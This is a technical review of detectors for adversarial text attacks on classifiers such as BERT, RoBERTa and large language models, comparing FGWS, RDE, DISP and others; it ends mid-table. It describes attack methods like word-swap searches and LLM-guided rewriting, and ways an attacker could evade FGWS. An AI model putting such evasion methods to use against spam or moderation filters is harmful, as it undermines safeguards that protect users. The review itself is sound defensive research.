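# Detecting adversarial text without assuming how the attack works: reference-model detectors and their limits

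## How text classifiers are attacked and how a detector is judged

A text classifier is a program that assigns text a label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, favourable or unfavourable film review, or sports or business news. Swapping a few words for synonyms, or misspelling one, can often make the program choose the wrong label, even though a human reader would understand the text as before. Spammers can use such edits to evade spam filters, and people posting hateful content can use them to evade moderation filters.

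Defenders can retrain the classifier on edited texts, but this takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kinds of edit in the training set. A detector, which takes less computation, is a separate procedure that labels each incoming text as adversarial or clean. Most signs that distinguish the two depend on how the attacker works. In *TREATED*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2021) proposed a detector that they say needs no assumption about the attack. It compares the predictions of several models on the same text.

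### From words to a label

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table. Each vector has 300 numbers in the smaller networks that TREATED protects and 768 in the pre-trained language model RoBERTa. Later layers combine the vectors into features of the whole text, and a last step turns these features into a probability for each label. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one label to another.

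An attacker on an image classifier can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because the attacker has to replace one token with another, and each replacement selects a different row of the embedding table.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, define the result with the help of two classifiers: the victim model F, which the attacker wants to fool, and an imaginary oracle F\*, which is always right. An edited text x′ made from a clean text x is an adversarial example if

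F\*(x) = F(x) ≠ F(x′)

and if the pair passes certain checks of likeness, such as a minimum similarity in meaning. So the victim must have been right about the clean text and must now give the edited one a different label. The formula never applies the oracle to x′, though. Whether the true label has survived the editing depends entirely on the checks, and in practice these are automatic scores.

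*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) gives a short example from a film review, which originally reads "skillful as he is, mr. shyamalan is undone by his pretensions". One attack on a small neural network changed only "skillful" to "crafty" and "mr" to "mister". Another changed only "mr" to "love". Any careful reader would notice that change, but the verdict on the film is still clear.

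### The attacks that the tests use

Seven attacks recur in the tests of detectors. Most of them run the same loop: query the victim model, find the words that matter most to its prediction, edit those first, and stop when the label flips. TextFooler is the standard case. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, write its ranking step as

importance of word w = P(x) − P(x without w)

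where P is the victim's probability for the correct label. If deleting "dreadful" lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the word scores 0.35 and goes near the top of the list. TextFooler then tries replacements whose vectors lie close to the original word's, working down the list until the prediction changes.

The success rates in the table come from Yoo and colleagues, who attacked BERT, a pre-trained language model that researchers adapt to classification. They used film reviews (the IMDB dataset) and news topics (AG-News). Their comparison did not include the last three attacks in the table.

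| Attack | Unit edited | How it chooses the place | What it puts there | Success, IMDB / AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word | deletes each word in turn, ranks by the fall in probability | a word with a nearby vector | 99% / 81% |
| TF-adjusted | word | as TextFooler | as TextFooler, under stricter similarity limits | 11% / 5% |
| PWWS | word | weighs a word's importance together with the effect of swapping it | a synonym from the WordNet dictionary | 97% / 57% |
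| BAE | word | deletes each word in turn | a word that BERT proposes for the gap | 64% / 14% |
| Genetic | word | breeds a population of edited versions | a word with a nearby vector that also fits the context | – |
| DeepWordBug | character | ranks words by importance | a misspelling | – |
| TextBugger | both | ranks words by importance | a misspelling or another word | – |

TextFooler and TF-adjusted differ only in their limits. TextFooler accepts an edited text if a sentence encoder, a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, rates it at least 0.84 similar to the original. TF-adjusted requires 0.98, and raises the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9. The success rate on IMDB drops from 99% to 11%, so much of TextFooler's success comes from edits that stricter limits would reject. BAE has a different weakness, which is that the word it chooses can fit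 the gap perfectly but change the meaning. In one of the reviews that Singh and colleagues print, BAE changed a "powerful" piece of film-making to a "short" one.

Human readers spot some of these edits more easily than others. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a test of attacks on automated peer review, reports that annotators who knew of an attack and read closely located 96% of DeepWordBug's misspellings but fewer of TextFooler's synonyms.

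All seven attacks date from 2018 to 2020. Recent work still uses them partly because researchers generate attacks with TextAttack, a software library that offers little support for newer methods, as *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) acknowledges.

### Level and strength

An attack's perturbation level is the unit of text it edits. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) uses the common division into characters ("moive" for "movie"), words and sentences.

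Attacks also differ in perturbation strength, which covers how much of the text an attack changes and how confident the victim becomes in the wrong label. An ordinary attack stops at the first version that flips the label, when the victim's confidence in the wrong label may be only 52%. Yoo and colleagues also built versions of TextFooler and PWWS that keep editing until that confidence passes 90%, or 99% in a harsher setting. These versions still only swap words, so the level of the attack is unchanged, but the resulting text lies much farther past the decision boundary.

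Papers on detection tend to call a method general when it handles attacks at several perturbation levels. For example, Zhu and colleagues present TREATED as a defence against attacks "of various perturbation levels" and test it on word edits, character edits and a mixture of the two, but they do not vary the strength of the attacks. A detector could handle all these levels and still miss a word-level attack that continues past the classifier's decision boundary.

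### Scoring a detector

Suppose we run a detector on 100 adversarial texts and 100 clean ones, and it flags 80 of the adversarial texts and 10 of the clean ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 80% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 10%. Of its 90 flags, 80 are correct, so its precision is 89%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, here 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80) = 0.84.

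Many detectors give each text a score, and the user picks the threshold above which a text counts as adversarial. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean texts. The AUC (area under the curve of TPR against FPR) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random adversarial text scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two adversarial texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the adversarial text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

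Precision and F1 depend on the base rate, the share of incoming texts that are adversarial, while TPR, FPR and AUC do not. If the same detector receives 900 clean texts instead of 100, it raises 90 false alarms. TPR and FPR stay the same, but precision falls to 47% and F1 to 0.59. The F1 of Yoo and colleagues' detector fell from 95.0% to 73.7% when the adversarial share dropped from roughly half to about one in ten, while its TPR stayed at 98.8%. Attacks on a working spam filter or review site may well be far rarer than that.

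The paper defines TPR as the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, which is precision. But the test set is half adversarial and half clean, and a tenth of the clean texts are flagged, so precision could not exceed 91%. Many of the reported values are higher than that. They make sense as the ordinary TPR, the share of adversarial texts that are flagged.

### Where the test texts come from

Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to assemble a test set. A researcher can draw two separate samples, attack one and leave the other clean, which allows any ratio between them. Or the researcher can attack a single sample and use its original texts as the clean part, in which case the ratio depends on how often the attack succeeds.

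TREATED's test set is a variant of the paired design, with 1,000 adversarial texts for each attack and their 1,000 originals. Attacks normally start only from texts that the victim labels correctly, so the clean half presumably contains no texts that the victim mislabels. Models are most likely to disagree on such texts, so leaving them out probably makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in use.

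Researchers also tend to discard attacks that fail to flip the label, as Yoo and colleagues and Tuck and Verma did in their main tests. This follows the definition, since a failed attempt is not an adversarial example. But a deployed detector will also receive failed attempts, which make up about nine in ten TF-adjusted attacks. When Yoo and colleagues included them as texts to flag, the AUC barely changed for TextFooler and PWWS but dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted, which fail more often and so added more of these texts. Part of the drop should not count against the detector, because some failed attempts are almost identical to the clean text. Still, the published scores may measure how well a detector identifies flipped labels more than how well it identifies edited text.

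### What a detector can take for granted

Every detector rests on something. The assumptions in the literature fall into five kinds, and a single method may make several of them.

- Attack examples are available. Tuck and Verma's detector, GPS, learns from thousands of texts, half of them adversarial. Trained on DeepWordBug, it reached an F1 of 0.94 on that attack and 0.65 on BERT-Attack, which swaps words. Other methods use attack examples only to set a threshold.
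- The defender can see inside the victim model, down to its gradients or internal features. Its owner can. A customer who rents the model through a web interface usually cannot.
- The edited words have some telling property: they are rare, misspelt or out of place in the sentence.
- The adversarial text sits close to the decision boundary. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, argue that attacks often push a text only just across, to preserve its meaning, which leaves the victim's prediction easy to upset. GPS starts from a similar idea.
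- The attacker does not know about the detector. The standard attacks query the victim and nothing else. An adaptive attacker, who knows of the detector, would search for edits that fool both.

The TREATED paper criticises earlier work for its assumptions, citing word frequency and perturbation level as examples. It does not discuss closeness to the decision boundary or an attacker who knows about the detector.

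### How vulnerable classifiers still are

Classifiers of BERT's generation remain easy to fool. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) allowed 150 to 1,000 queries per text, depending on its length. Across four datasets, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 56 to 80% of texts and TextBugger on 57 to 76%. The effect of an attack also depends heavily on the task. In Singh and colleagues' tests, BAE cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2 to 36.5% on film reviews, but only from 95.1 to 81.6% on news topics. This may be because so many words in a news story indicate its topic that swapping a few doesn't hide it.

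Gidatkar and colleagues report a larger contrast, with 45 of 48 attacks succeeding on BERT and none on RoBERTa. This result deserves little weight because their BERT scored 48% on a two-label task before any attack, no better than chance, and they ran only seven attacks on RoBERTa.

Large language models, which can classify text from a plain instruction, are also vulnerable to attack. Guo and colleagues attacked three of them with word swaps, seeing only the predicted label and using at most 50 queries per short film review and 200 per Yelp review. The attacks succeeded on about 90% of the film reviews with LLaMA2, 97% with Vicuna and roughly 70% with a model that the paper calls GPT-4o. On Yelp, the success rates were 63%, 75% and 51%, respectively.

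These rates probably overstate how often the attacks succeeded. The attacks on GPT-4o changed between a fifth and a third of the words in the film reviews. Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label texts from attacks on BERT, and on short film reviews the volunteers chose the original label only 63 to 70% of the time. There is no matching figure for unedited reviews, so the volunteers may have disagreed with some of the original labels even without the edits. But many of the attacks counted as successful probably changed what the review said, and in those cases the victim model was not obviously wrong.

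In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. Typos, synonyms and paraphrases made without guidance succeeded about 1% of the time or less. Guo and colleagues' success rates were much higher, probably in large part because their attacks search through dozens of versions of each text, though the models and tasks also differ. *JevAdvBench* (2026) likewise finds that classic edits "barely move" Jev, a recent decision model.

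Rewriting guided by another language model worked far better in Sultana and colleagues' tests, succeeding on 47 to 97% of texts against GPT-4o and 61 to 100% against Llama. Both victim models date from 2024, and the figures may also be inflated because a language model judged whether the rewritten text kept its meaning. Zhu and colleagues test RTD-Guard only on word swaps, partly because they argue that sentence-level rewriting seldom succeeds and drifts from the original meaning. Given Sultana and colleagues' results, the claim that such rewriting seldom succeeds now looks doubtful for attacks on large language models.

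## FGWS: flagging texts whose rare words change the prediction

Frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS) is the method that the TREATED paper criticises for relying on word frequency. An attacker who replaces a common word with a synonym usually ends up with a rarer word. FGWS therefore replaces the rare words in an incoming text with more common ones and runs the classifier again. If the classifier becomes much less confident in its original label, that label probably depended on the rare words, and FGWS flags the text.

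### How much rarer the substitutes are

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, ran four attacks on 2,000 IMDB reviews and on the 1,821 test texts of SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews. The attacks were Genetic, PWWS and two simple baselines, Random and Prioritized. Random replaces randomly chosen words with random WordNet synonyms, while Prioritized picks the synonym that most lowers the victim model's confidence in the correct label.

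The table gives the mean log frequencies of the old and new words in swaps made by attacks on RoBERTa. A word's log frequency is the natural logarithm of the number of times it occurs in the victim's training set, so a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 and a difference of 2.5 is a factor of about 12.

| Attack | IMDB, old → new word | Cohen's d | SST-2, old → new word | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
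| Random | 7.6 → 3.4 | 1.6 | 5.4 → 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Prioritized | 7.6 → 3.6 | 1.5 | 5.4 → 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Genetic | 6.5 → 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.4 → 1.9 | 1.2 |
| PWWS | 6.9 → 4.4 | 1.0 | 4.8 → 2.9 | 0.9 |

Cohen's d is the gap between two means, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate gap and 0.8 a large one. Some of the gap comes from substitutes that never occur in the training set. Excluding them, d is still 0.9 to 1.3 on IMDB, but only 0.4 to 0.6 on SST-2. With a d of 0.4, the two groups overlap heavily. If both follow a bell curve, a random original word is more common than a random substitute only about 61% of the time.

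The paper also reports Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference. A factor above 100 counts as extreme evidence, and every comparison exceeds 10^55, mostly because there were so many swaps to count. The smallest factor is for Genetic on SST-2 without the unseen words, where d is just 0.4. The difference certainly exists, but its size matters more for a detector, which has to judge one text at a time.

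The largest gaps in the table come from Random, which never uses the victim model. This suggests that most of the drop in frequency comes from the thesaurus, since synonyms of a common word are usually rarer than the word itself. Rarity may also make a substitution more damaging, at least to weaker models. When the victim was an LSTM, a small network that reads a text word by word, the new words on IMDB had a mean log frequency of 3.5 under Random and 2.8 under Prioritized, so the most damaging synonyms were rarer than average. RoBERTa showed no such effect.

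### The algorithm

Let φ(w) be the log frequency of a word w in the training set, and f(X)_y the victim model's probability for label y on text X. FGWS has two thresholds, δ for word frequency and γ for the drop in confidence, and works in four steps.

1. Collect every word in the text X with φ(w) < δ.
2. For each of these words, list its WordNet synonyms and its K nearest neighbours in GloVe, a public table of word vectors. K is 6 for IMDB and 8 for SST-2.
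3. Take the most frequent candidate on the list and swap it in if it is more frequent than the word itself. This gives a new text X′.
4. Let y be the label that the victim gives to X. Flag X if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

The defender needs the victim's probabilities and the word counts of its training set, but no access to its internal features.

In the paper's example, RoBERTa labels "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as favourable with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changes "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa then labels the sentence unfavourable with 56.3% confidence. Both new words are rare, so FGWS replaces them with "smart" and "sweet", which restores the favourable label at 99.9% confidence. The probability of the unfavourable label drops from 56.3% to 0.1%, so FGWS flags the text for any γ up to 0.56.

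FGWS can restore the original label without recovering the original words. The Genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", which RoBERTa classified as positive. FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", which restored the negative label.

The same replacements can also damage a clean text. In one SST-2 sentence, FGWS changed the skateboarder's name "tony hawk" to "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" to "new sea music", which flipped the prediction and raised a false alarm. In an IMDB review, "wholeheartedly recommend" became "disagree recommend". GloVe places words close together when they occur in similar contexts, so neighbouring words may differ in meaning or even be opposites. In *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) object to synonym-swapping detectors because the swapped text doesn't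 always resemble normal text, which makes a change in the prediction weaker evidence of an attack. Their own detector masks words and lets a language model fill the gaps.

FGWS also misses attacks that use fairly common words. The Genetic attack flipped the label of one IMDB review by changing "old" to "ancient". In the training set, "old" occurs about 3,100 times and "ancient" about 160 times. FGWS replaced nothing, presumably because "ancient" was still above the frequency threshold δ, so the label stayed wrong.

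### Setting the two thresholds

Mozes and colleagues chose δ separately for each model and dataset. They attacked the validation texts with Prioritized, tried eleven values of δ from the lowest to the highest word frequency, and compared how well FGWS detected the attacks. They then set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of the clean validation texts. FGWS therefore needs adversarial examples to set δ, although it isn't trained on them as a classifier would be. Mozes and colleagues state that they assume the defender has the two baseline attacks.

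A false positive budget of 10% is generous. If one incoming text in a hundred were adversarial, and FGWS caught 76% of those while flagging 9% of the clean texts, only about one flag in thirteen would be correct. In the paper's tests at stricter budgets of 1% and 5%, FGWS caught 34% to 90% of adversarial texts on IMDB and 32% to 67% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the budget.

### Results against DISP and a simpler baseline

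The main competing method was DISP, introduced in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) to find and repair edited words. It consists of two models built on BERT. The first classifies each token as edited or unedited, and is trained on a random mix of character edits and word swaps. The second hides each suspicious token, uses the two tokens on either side to estimate what vector belongs in the gap, and inserts the word with the nearest vector.

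DISP detects typos far better than plausible word substitutions. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on SST-2, its F1 for spotting edited tokens was 0.93 when the attack inserted a character and 0.51 when it swapped in a word with a nearby vector. On the longer IMDB reviews, the scores were 0.65 and 0.20.

Mozes and colleagues compared the two detectors on attacks against RoBERTa. The table shows the TPR in percent. Both detectors had an FPR of about 9% on IMDB and 11–12% on SST-2.

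| Attack | IMDB, DISP | IMDB, FGWS | SST-2, DISP | SST-2, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6 | 83.5 | 66.2 | 61.3 |
| Prioritized | 87.8 | 92.0 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Genetic | 70.4 | 81.5 | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| PWWS | 66.2 | 76.4 | 59.6 | 65.6 |

FGWS clearly outperforms DISP on IMDB, which is impressive for a method with no trained parts. However, the two figures in the paper's abstract make it look somewhat better than it is. The best F1, 91.4%, is for Prioritized on IMDB, the attack also used to set δ. The largest lead over DISP, 13.0 points of F1, is for Random on IMDB, a weak attack that left RoBERTa 87.3% accurate. For Genetic and PWWS, the lead on IMDB was about 7 points. On SST-2, FGWS tied with DISP on Genetic and led by 4.6 points on PWWS.

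The replacements also correct many of the wrong predictions. The PWWS attack cut RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB to 41.0%. FGWS's replacements raised it to 75.4%, compared with 68.7% for DISP. On clean texts, the replacements lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 points.

For the LSTM and a CNN, a small network that reads short runs of words, FGWS was compared with a simpler baseline, naive word substitutions (NWS), instead of DISP. NWS replaces only words that never occur in the training set, and picks a related word at random. Against Genetic and PWWS on IMDB, NWS reached F1 scores of 34 to 45% and FGWS 77 to 84%. Replacing rare words as well as unseen ones, and choosing the most common replacement, therefore helps a great deal. On SST-2, FGWS scored only 60 to 64%. If the FPR there was close to the 10% budget, FGWS caught about half of the attacks.

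A later comparison is broader but less informative about FGWS. *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (Biju, Sriram et al., 2022) tested FGWS, NWS and DISP on ten tasks with eleven types of attack. It reports that its own detector, AdvNet, beat the best of the three on each task, by 7.45% on average. But AdvNet trains on adversarial texts from the same eleven attacks it has to detect, an advantage FGWS doesn't have.

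### Attacks that choose different words

Yoo and colleagues put the rare-word assumption to a harder test, because their benchmark includes attacks that Mozes and colleagues had not tried. They also gave FGWS more help than the original paper did, by tuning δ separately for every attack on held-out examples of that attack. These are the TPRs of FGWS in percent, at an FPR of 10%, with BERT as the victim:

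| Dataset | PWWS | TextFooler | TF-adjusted | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.2 | 84.6 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Yelp | 88.9 | 84.6 | 79.7 | 62.4 |
| AG-News | 91.0 | 82.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| SST-2 | 79.9 | 60.8 | – | 34.7 |

TF-adjusted produced too few successful attacks on SST-2 to score. With RoBERTa as the victim, the results were similar.

Yoo and colleagues attribute the low scores on BAE and TF-adjusted to these attacks' stricter limits, which rule out the odder substitutes. That fits TF-adjusted well, since it differs from TextFooler only in its limits. For BAE there is probably a second reason. FGWS could replace "odoriferous" with "sweet" because it looks up synonyms in WordNet, which is also where PWWS found "odoriferous". BAE takes its substitutes from BERT. When it changes a "powerful" film to a "short" one, "short" is a common word, and "powerful" is not among its synonyms. The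 published scores can't separate the two explanations, but FGWS does best on PWWS, the attack that also uses WordNet.

All the detectors in the benchmark did worse on SST-2, and Yoo and colleagues suspect this is because its texts are short, with a median of 16 words against 161 for IMDB. This makes sense for FGWS, because one bad replacement can flip the label of a clean text that short. The defender then has to raise γ to keep false positives within the 10% limit, and FGWS misses more attacks.

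Stronger attacks, however, don't hurt FGWS. Yoo and colleagues made stronger versions of TextFooler and PWWS that aim for 90% confidence in the wrong label. On IMDB, the AUC of FGWS was 0.8 to 2.5 points higher on these than on the ordinary versions. The extra edits probably add more rare words, and the higher confidence in the wrong label can drop further when FGWS replaces them. So FGWS doesn't depend on adversarial texts lying close to the decision boundary.

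### Attackers who avoid rare words

Mozes and colleagues note that an attacker could try to evade FGWS by avoiding substitutes that are rarer than the words they replace. In preliminary experiments, they restricted their attacks to substitutes of equal frequency, and they report that the attacks became much weaker because so few candidates were left. They give no figures and don't say whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeed.

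This reply is only partly convincing. An attacker doesn't need substitutes as common as the original words, only ones above δ, because FGWS ignores every word above that threshold, as it ignored "ancient". The shortage of candidates also depends on where the attack gets its words. An attack limited to a thesaurus may soon run out of common synonyms, but one that uses suggestions from a language model or a person has many more to choose from.

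There is some evidence that people rely less on rare words than automated attacks do. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed 170 IMDB reviews that 43 crowdworkers had edited, word by word, to fool a RoBERTa model. They kept only texts whose sentiment other crowdworkers judged unchanged. On average, the workers' substitutes were rarer than the original words by 0.6 on the log scale, a factor of less than 2. The gap was 2.5 for TextFooler, a factor of about 12, and 2.0 for BAE. Cohen's d was 0.2 for the workers and at least 0.5 for every automated attack. If the differences follow a bell curve, about four in ten of the workers' swaps made the word more common, compared with about three in ten for BAE and one in six for TextFooler.

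The workers also needed only about 11 queries per text, while one automated attack needed 140,000. They succeeded less often than the automated attacks, but the difference disappeared when the edits had to pass strict quality checks. The study measured word frequency, not detection, so it doesn't show how many of these texts FGWS would catch. It does show that an attack can succeed with little help from rare words. Rewriting by a language model, which worked best against GPT-4o in Sultana and colleagues' tests, may also rely little on rare words.

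### From single words to word pairs

A common word can still be unusual in its place. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, therefore extended the frequency analysis to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. They define the n-gram frequency of a text as the average number of times that its n-grams occur in the training set:

Φₙ(x) = (1 / (L − n + 1)) · Σᵢ φ(gᵢ)

Here L is the number of words in the text, gᵢ is the n-gram that starts at word i, and φ(gᵢ) is its count, without the logarithm that FGWS takes.

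In one of their examples, an attack changes "impressed" to "stunning" in a sentence about small children who "will be impressed by this tired retread". The new word is more common than the old one (22 occurrences versus 6), so analyzing single words reveals nothing suspicious. But the pairs "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur in the training set, while the original pairs occur once and four times.

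Lu and colleagues ran six word-level attacks on three models and two datasets and recorded how often the attacks lowered the text's n-gram frequency.

| n | Lower | Unchanged | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

Word pairs work best, but only slightly better than single words. Longer n-grams are often missing from the training set even before the attack, so their counts can't fall. All six attacks take their replacement words from a dictionary or a table of word vectors. None uses a language model as BAE does, so the figure of roughly 90% applies to the kind of attack on which FGWS already works. Random synonyms would probably also lower the frequency in most cases, as they did in Mozes and colleagues' counts.

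The study does strengthen the case that rare wording itself confuses classifiers. When Lu and colleagues swapped words at random, without any attack, the models were less accurate on texts whose n-gram frequency had fallen than on texts where it had risen. They then trained classifiers on texts with rarer word pairs to make them more robust. On IMDB, this raised average accuracy under attack from 10.7% to 69.3%, similar to the 68.2% reached by the usual method of training on the most damaging edits.

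They did not build a detector, and building one would be harder than the table suggests. The percentages compare each edited text with its original, which a detector would not have. It would have to determine from the edited text alone whether "be stunning" results from an attack or is just a word pair missing from the training set, and clean texts contain plenty of such pairs.

### Why misspellings fall outside the method

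Character-level attacks fit the rare-word assumption even better than synonym swaps do, since a misspelling such as "moive" will rarely occur in the training set. Mozes and colleagues left such attacks out of their analysis because they lower word frequency by construction, so measuring the drop would prove little.

FGWS usually fails on character edits because it can't find a replacement for the edited word. "Moive" is below δ, but WordNet has no entry for it and GloVe usually has no vector. Without a candidate, the word stays where it is, so X′ is the same as X and the confidence doesn't change. Some misspellings are so common that GloVe has vectors for them, and in one clean IMDB review FGWS corrected "cheesey" to "cheesy". But an attack like DeepWordBug, which scrambles letters arbitrarily, rarely produces such common misspellings. If the edit produces a real word, such as "beast" for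 "best", replacing it with a synonym doesn't recover the original meaning.

Running a spell-checker first would repair many of the typos, but it is a poor detector. Zhou and colleagues found that a spell-checker caught 94% of the words with an inserted character in IMDB reviews, but the attacker had changed only about 4% of the words it corrected. The rest were names, slang and the reviewers' own mistakes.

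## RDE: flagging texts whose internal features are unusual

Robust density estimation (RDE) uses the features that the victim model computes from a text, rather than the words themselves. Following an idea from novelty detection, it estimates where ordinary texts lie in the feature space and flags any text that lies elsewhere. Yoo and colleagues, who published RDE together with the benchmark on which FGWS did poorly against BAE and TF-adjusted, claim that RDE makes no assumption about the attack. It requires the victim's training texts and access to the victim's internal features, but no adversarial texts for training or tuning.

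### From a text to a likelihood

BERT and RoBERTa turn each text into a vector z of 768 numbers, from which a last step computes the label probabilities. Texts with the same label tend to form a cluster in this space, because the model has learned to separate the labels. RDE describes each cluster by a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions:

density of z under label k ∝ exp(−d²/2), where d² = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

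Here μₖ is the centre of the cluster, and the covariance matrix Σₖ describes how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance d measures how far a text lies from the centre relative to that spread. Suppose the cluster has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Moving one unit from the centre along the wide direction adds 0.25 to d², while moving one unit along the narrow direction adds 100.

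RDE works in five steps.

1. Compute z for 8,000 of the victim's training texts.
2. Compress each vector to 100 numbers with kernel PCA. Ordinary PCA (principal component analysis) keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest. The kernel version first applies a non-linear transformation, so it can also capture curved patterns.
3. For each label, search for the subset of texts, slightly more than half, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant reflects the volume of the cluster, so this search, the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method, finds a compact core and leaves out the outliers.
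4. Compute μₖ and Σₖ from that core.
5. Compress the features of an incoming text in the same way, and compute its likelihood under the Gaussian of the label that the victim predicts. Flag the text if the likelihood is below a threshold.

If an attacker has pushed a favourable review across to "unfavourable", RDE therefore checks how well it fits among the unfavourable training reviews.

### Why a plain Gaussian fails in 768 dimensions

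A covariance matrix for 768 features has about 295,000 distinct entries, but a task with two labels has only about 4,000 texts per label to estimate them from. Many features are also redundant, so the training texts hardly vary in some directions. Yoo and colleagues found variances as small as 10⁻¹² in such directions. Because d² divides by the variance, an error of 0.001 in the estimated centre can add (0.001)² / 10⁻¹², or one million, to d², whereas a normal direction adds about 1. Errors in uninformative directions can therefore dominate d². Compressing the features to 100 dimensions removes most of these directions and leaves about 5,000 entries to estimate.

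Some training texts are also outliers, lying far from their own cluster or even inside the wrong one. They pull the estimated centre towards them and inflate the spread, which makes unusual texts look more normal.

The table compares a plain Gaussian with RDE when BERT is the victim. It gives the TPR in percent at an FPR of 10%.

| Dataset | TextFooler, plain → RDE | PWWS, plain → RDE | BAE, plain → RDE | TF-adjusted, plain → RDE |
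|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 86.3 → 96.6 | 75.7 → 87.8 | 81.8 → 93.8 | 88.3 → 98.8 |
| Yelp | 41.3 → 97.9 | 41.8 → 92.7 | 42.3 → 97.1 | 38.5 → 99.8 |
| AG-News | 77.8 → 95.8 | 70.4 → 88.7 | 72.7 → 96.6 | 71.0 → 98.2 |
| SST-2 | 33.3 → 66.1 | 23.2 → 54.3 | 32.6 → 48.0 | – |

Kernel PCA accounts for most of the improvement. Against TextFooler on IMDB, it raised the TPR from 86.3% to 96.3% by itself, and MCD added only 0.3 points. MCD helped more on SST-2, where it raised the TPR against PWWS from 46.6% to 54.3%.

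### How well RDE detects ordinary attacks

The benchmark's detector tests cover four datasets, four attacks and two victim models. They exclude TF-adjusted on SST-2, where that attack rarely succeeded, which leaves 30 combinations. Yoo and colleagues compared RDE with FGWS, the plain Gaussian and a detector that flags texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigns a low probability. RDE had the highest AUC in 29 combinations. The exception was PWWS on SST-2 with BERT as the victim, where FGWS led by 0.1 points on a scale of 100.

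However, AUC does not reflect some differences at the chosen threshold. In that combination, FGWS caught 80% of the attacks and RDE 54%, because FGWS happens to do well at an FPR of 10%. FGWS had a higher TPR than RDE in five combinations, all involving PWWS attacks.

RDE is weaker on the short texts of SST-2, with AUCs of 81 to 90, compared with 94 to 99 on the other datasets. The attacks may explain part of this gap. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) asked human readers to relabel attacked SST-2 sentences. Among the BAE texts that their own detector missed, the readers chose the opposite of the original label 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the texts it caught. In one example, BAE had changed films with "a bright sheen" to films with "a bad sheen". A detector is right not to flag such a text, because the new label is correct, but the benchmark counts this as a miss.

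RDE can also detect character-level edits. On an attack that misspells words, it reached AUCs of 91 to 93 on IMDB and AG-News. Its features come from the whole text, so it doesn't have to find the edited word or a replacement for it.

Later tests on ordinary attacks broadly confirm these results. When Zhu and colleagues tested their detector, RTD-Guard, they also reran RDE on the benchmark's BERT texts, where RDE's AUCs ranged from 94.4 to 98.0. RTD-Guard did better in 11 of 12 combinations, but they left out SST-2, RDE's weakest dataset.

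*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to nine attacks and dropped the assumption that clusters are Gaussian. Its detector, LAROUSSE, cuts the feature space with many random planes and averages the share of training texts that fall on the same side as the new text. A text on the outskirts of its cluster gets a low score. SST-2 was again the hardest dataset. When set to catch 90% of attacks, LAROUSSE also flagged 32% of clean texts with BERT as the victim and 29% with RoBERTa. A Mahalanobis detector on the same features flagged 50% and 44%. The paper attributes this baseline to Yoo and colleagues, but the baseline omits kernel PCA and MCD, so the comparison doesn't show that LAROUSSE is better than RDE.

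### Attacks that continue past the boundary

When an ordinary attack flips the label and stops, the text usually lies between two clusters, far from the centre of the one for its new label, so RDE gives it a low likelihood. If the attacker continues until the victim model is confident in the new label, the text's features move towards the wrong cluster and it starts to look like a normal member. RDE therefore relies on the assumption that the attack stops early.

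Yoo and colleagues tested this with their stronger versions of TextFooler and PWWS, set to 90% confidence. The table gives AUCs on IMDB, out of 100.

| Attack and victim | RDE, ordinary attack | RDE, stronger attack | RDE+, stronger attack | FGWS, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
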